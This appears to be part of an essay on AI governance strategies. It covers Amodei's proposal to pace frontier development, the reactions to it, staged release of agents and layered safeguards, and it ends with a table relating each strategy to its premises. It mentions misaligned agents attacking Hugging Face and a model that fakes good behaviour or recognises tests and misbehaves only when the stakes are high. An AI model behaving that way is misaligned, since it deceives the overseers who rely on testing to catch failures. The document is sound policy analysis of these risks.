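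According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder wanted to pace development because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do. He warned that within six to twelve months such agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

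Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement that included authoritarian governments. His plan shares the aim of Karnofsky's, which is to gain time for alignment research, but companies would keep training models and building agents throughout. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and stolen or copied models out of China. This fits the reasoning behind a short restriction, which doesn't need the agreement of a rival who is far enough behind.

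OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would be a much weaker measure, since unreleased models can also do harm, as they did in July.

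Companies that favour caution in general have also resisted specific safety measures. Aguirre recalls that most AI companies publicly or privately opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill he considered quite mild.

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentator Alberto's newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. He concluded that the slowdown wasn't going to happen. It would certainly be harder without government support, since Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems.

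In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose principles for a law and describe what Anthropic was already doing to follow them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for any temporary strategy, because extra time helps only if somebody can solve alignment within it.

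### Releasing agents in stages

In practice, the leading companies build more capable agents and release them in stages. A developer tests a model, gives it to a few vetted customers, watches for problems, improves the safeguards and widens access. It then repeats the process with the next model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, calls for more safeguards as models reach set levels of ability and risk.

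This strategy does not rely on premises 1 and 4. It needs premise 2 to hold for only a few months at a time, while defenders prepare, and premise 3 to hold for the people who get each model first. It leaves the whole alignment problem unsolved while the agents are already working.

Its defenders can say that developers learn things from real systems that they don't learn from theory. Amodei describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong when developers build AI badly. The defenders also rely on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. Dung and Mai, who note that OpenAI lists this approach among its core principles, illustrate it with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together one time in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail in the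 same circumstances, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

Today's alignment methods seem to share many weaknesses. Dung and Mai examined training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They judged that five of the seven conditions, including a model that fakes good behaviour and one that behaves differently outside training, could defeat all three methods. Their analysis is theoretical and they call it exploratory, but it suggests that spending on an unusual safeguard, such as Scientist AI, may improve safety more than spending on another layer of the usual kind.

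The most serious objection to staged release is that it depends on learning from failures, which is possible only if people survive them. A model that recognises tests could pass every stage and misbehave only when the stakes were high. The stages may also begin too late, because an agent can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as happened in July. The companies can answer that July's failure was survivable and that they learned from it, and that a careful developer who stopped would leave development to careless ones. Both points are fair, but they give no reason to think that the first failure of a far more capable model will be as mild.

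### The strategies and the premises

A government could combine several of these strategies. For example, it could use Aguirre's limits on computing power to enforce a temporary hold, and a company that releases agents in stages could put a predictor in front of them. The table shows what each strategy would need to work alone.

| Strategy | 1. A tool is dangerous only through its user's intent | 2. Restrictions keep dangerous people out | 3. People with access don't misuse it | 4. Nobody builds agents | Left for alignment research |
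|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the dangerous combination | Developers must demonstrate control | Needed, with caps that keep tightening | Needed | Enforced by law for the most capable systems | Guarantees for every powerful system that gets a licence |
| Predictor that vets agents | Needed for the predictor | Needed to keep the guardrail in place | Needed to keep the guardrail in place | Not needed | An honest predictor, and probably safer agents |
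| Deterrence and non-proliferation | Not needed | Needed against rogue actors | Partly replaced by the threat of sabotage | Not needed, except for bids to dominate | Every agent that states decide to use |
| Temporary hold at tool level | Needed during the hold | Needed during the hold | Needed during the hold | Needed during the hold | The whole problem, before the hold ends |
| Staged release | Not needed | Needed for months at a time | Needed for each model's first users | Not needed | The whole problem, while agents are in use |
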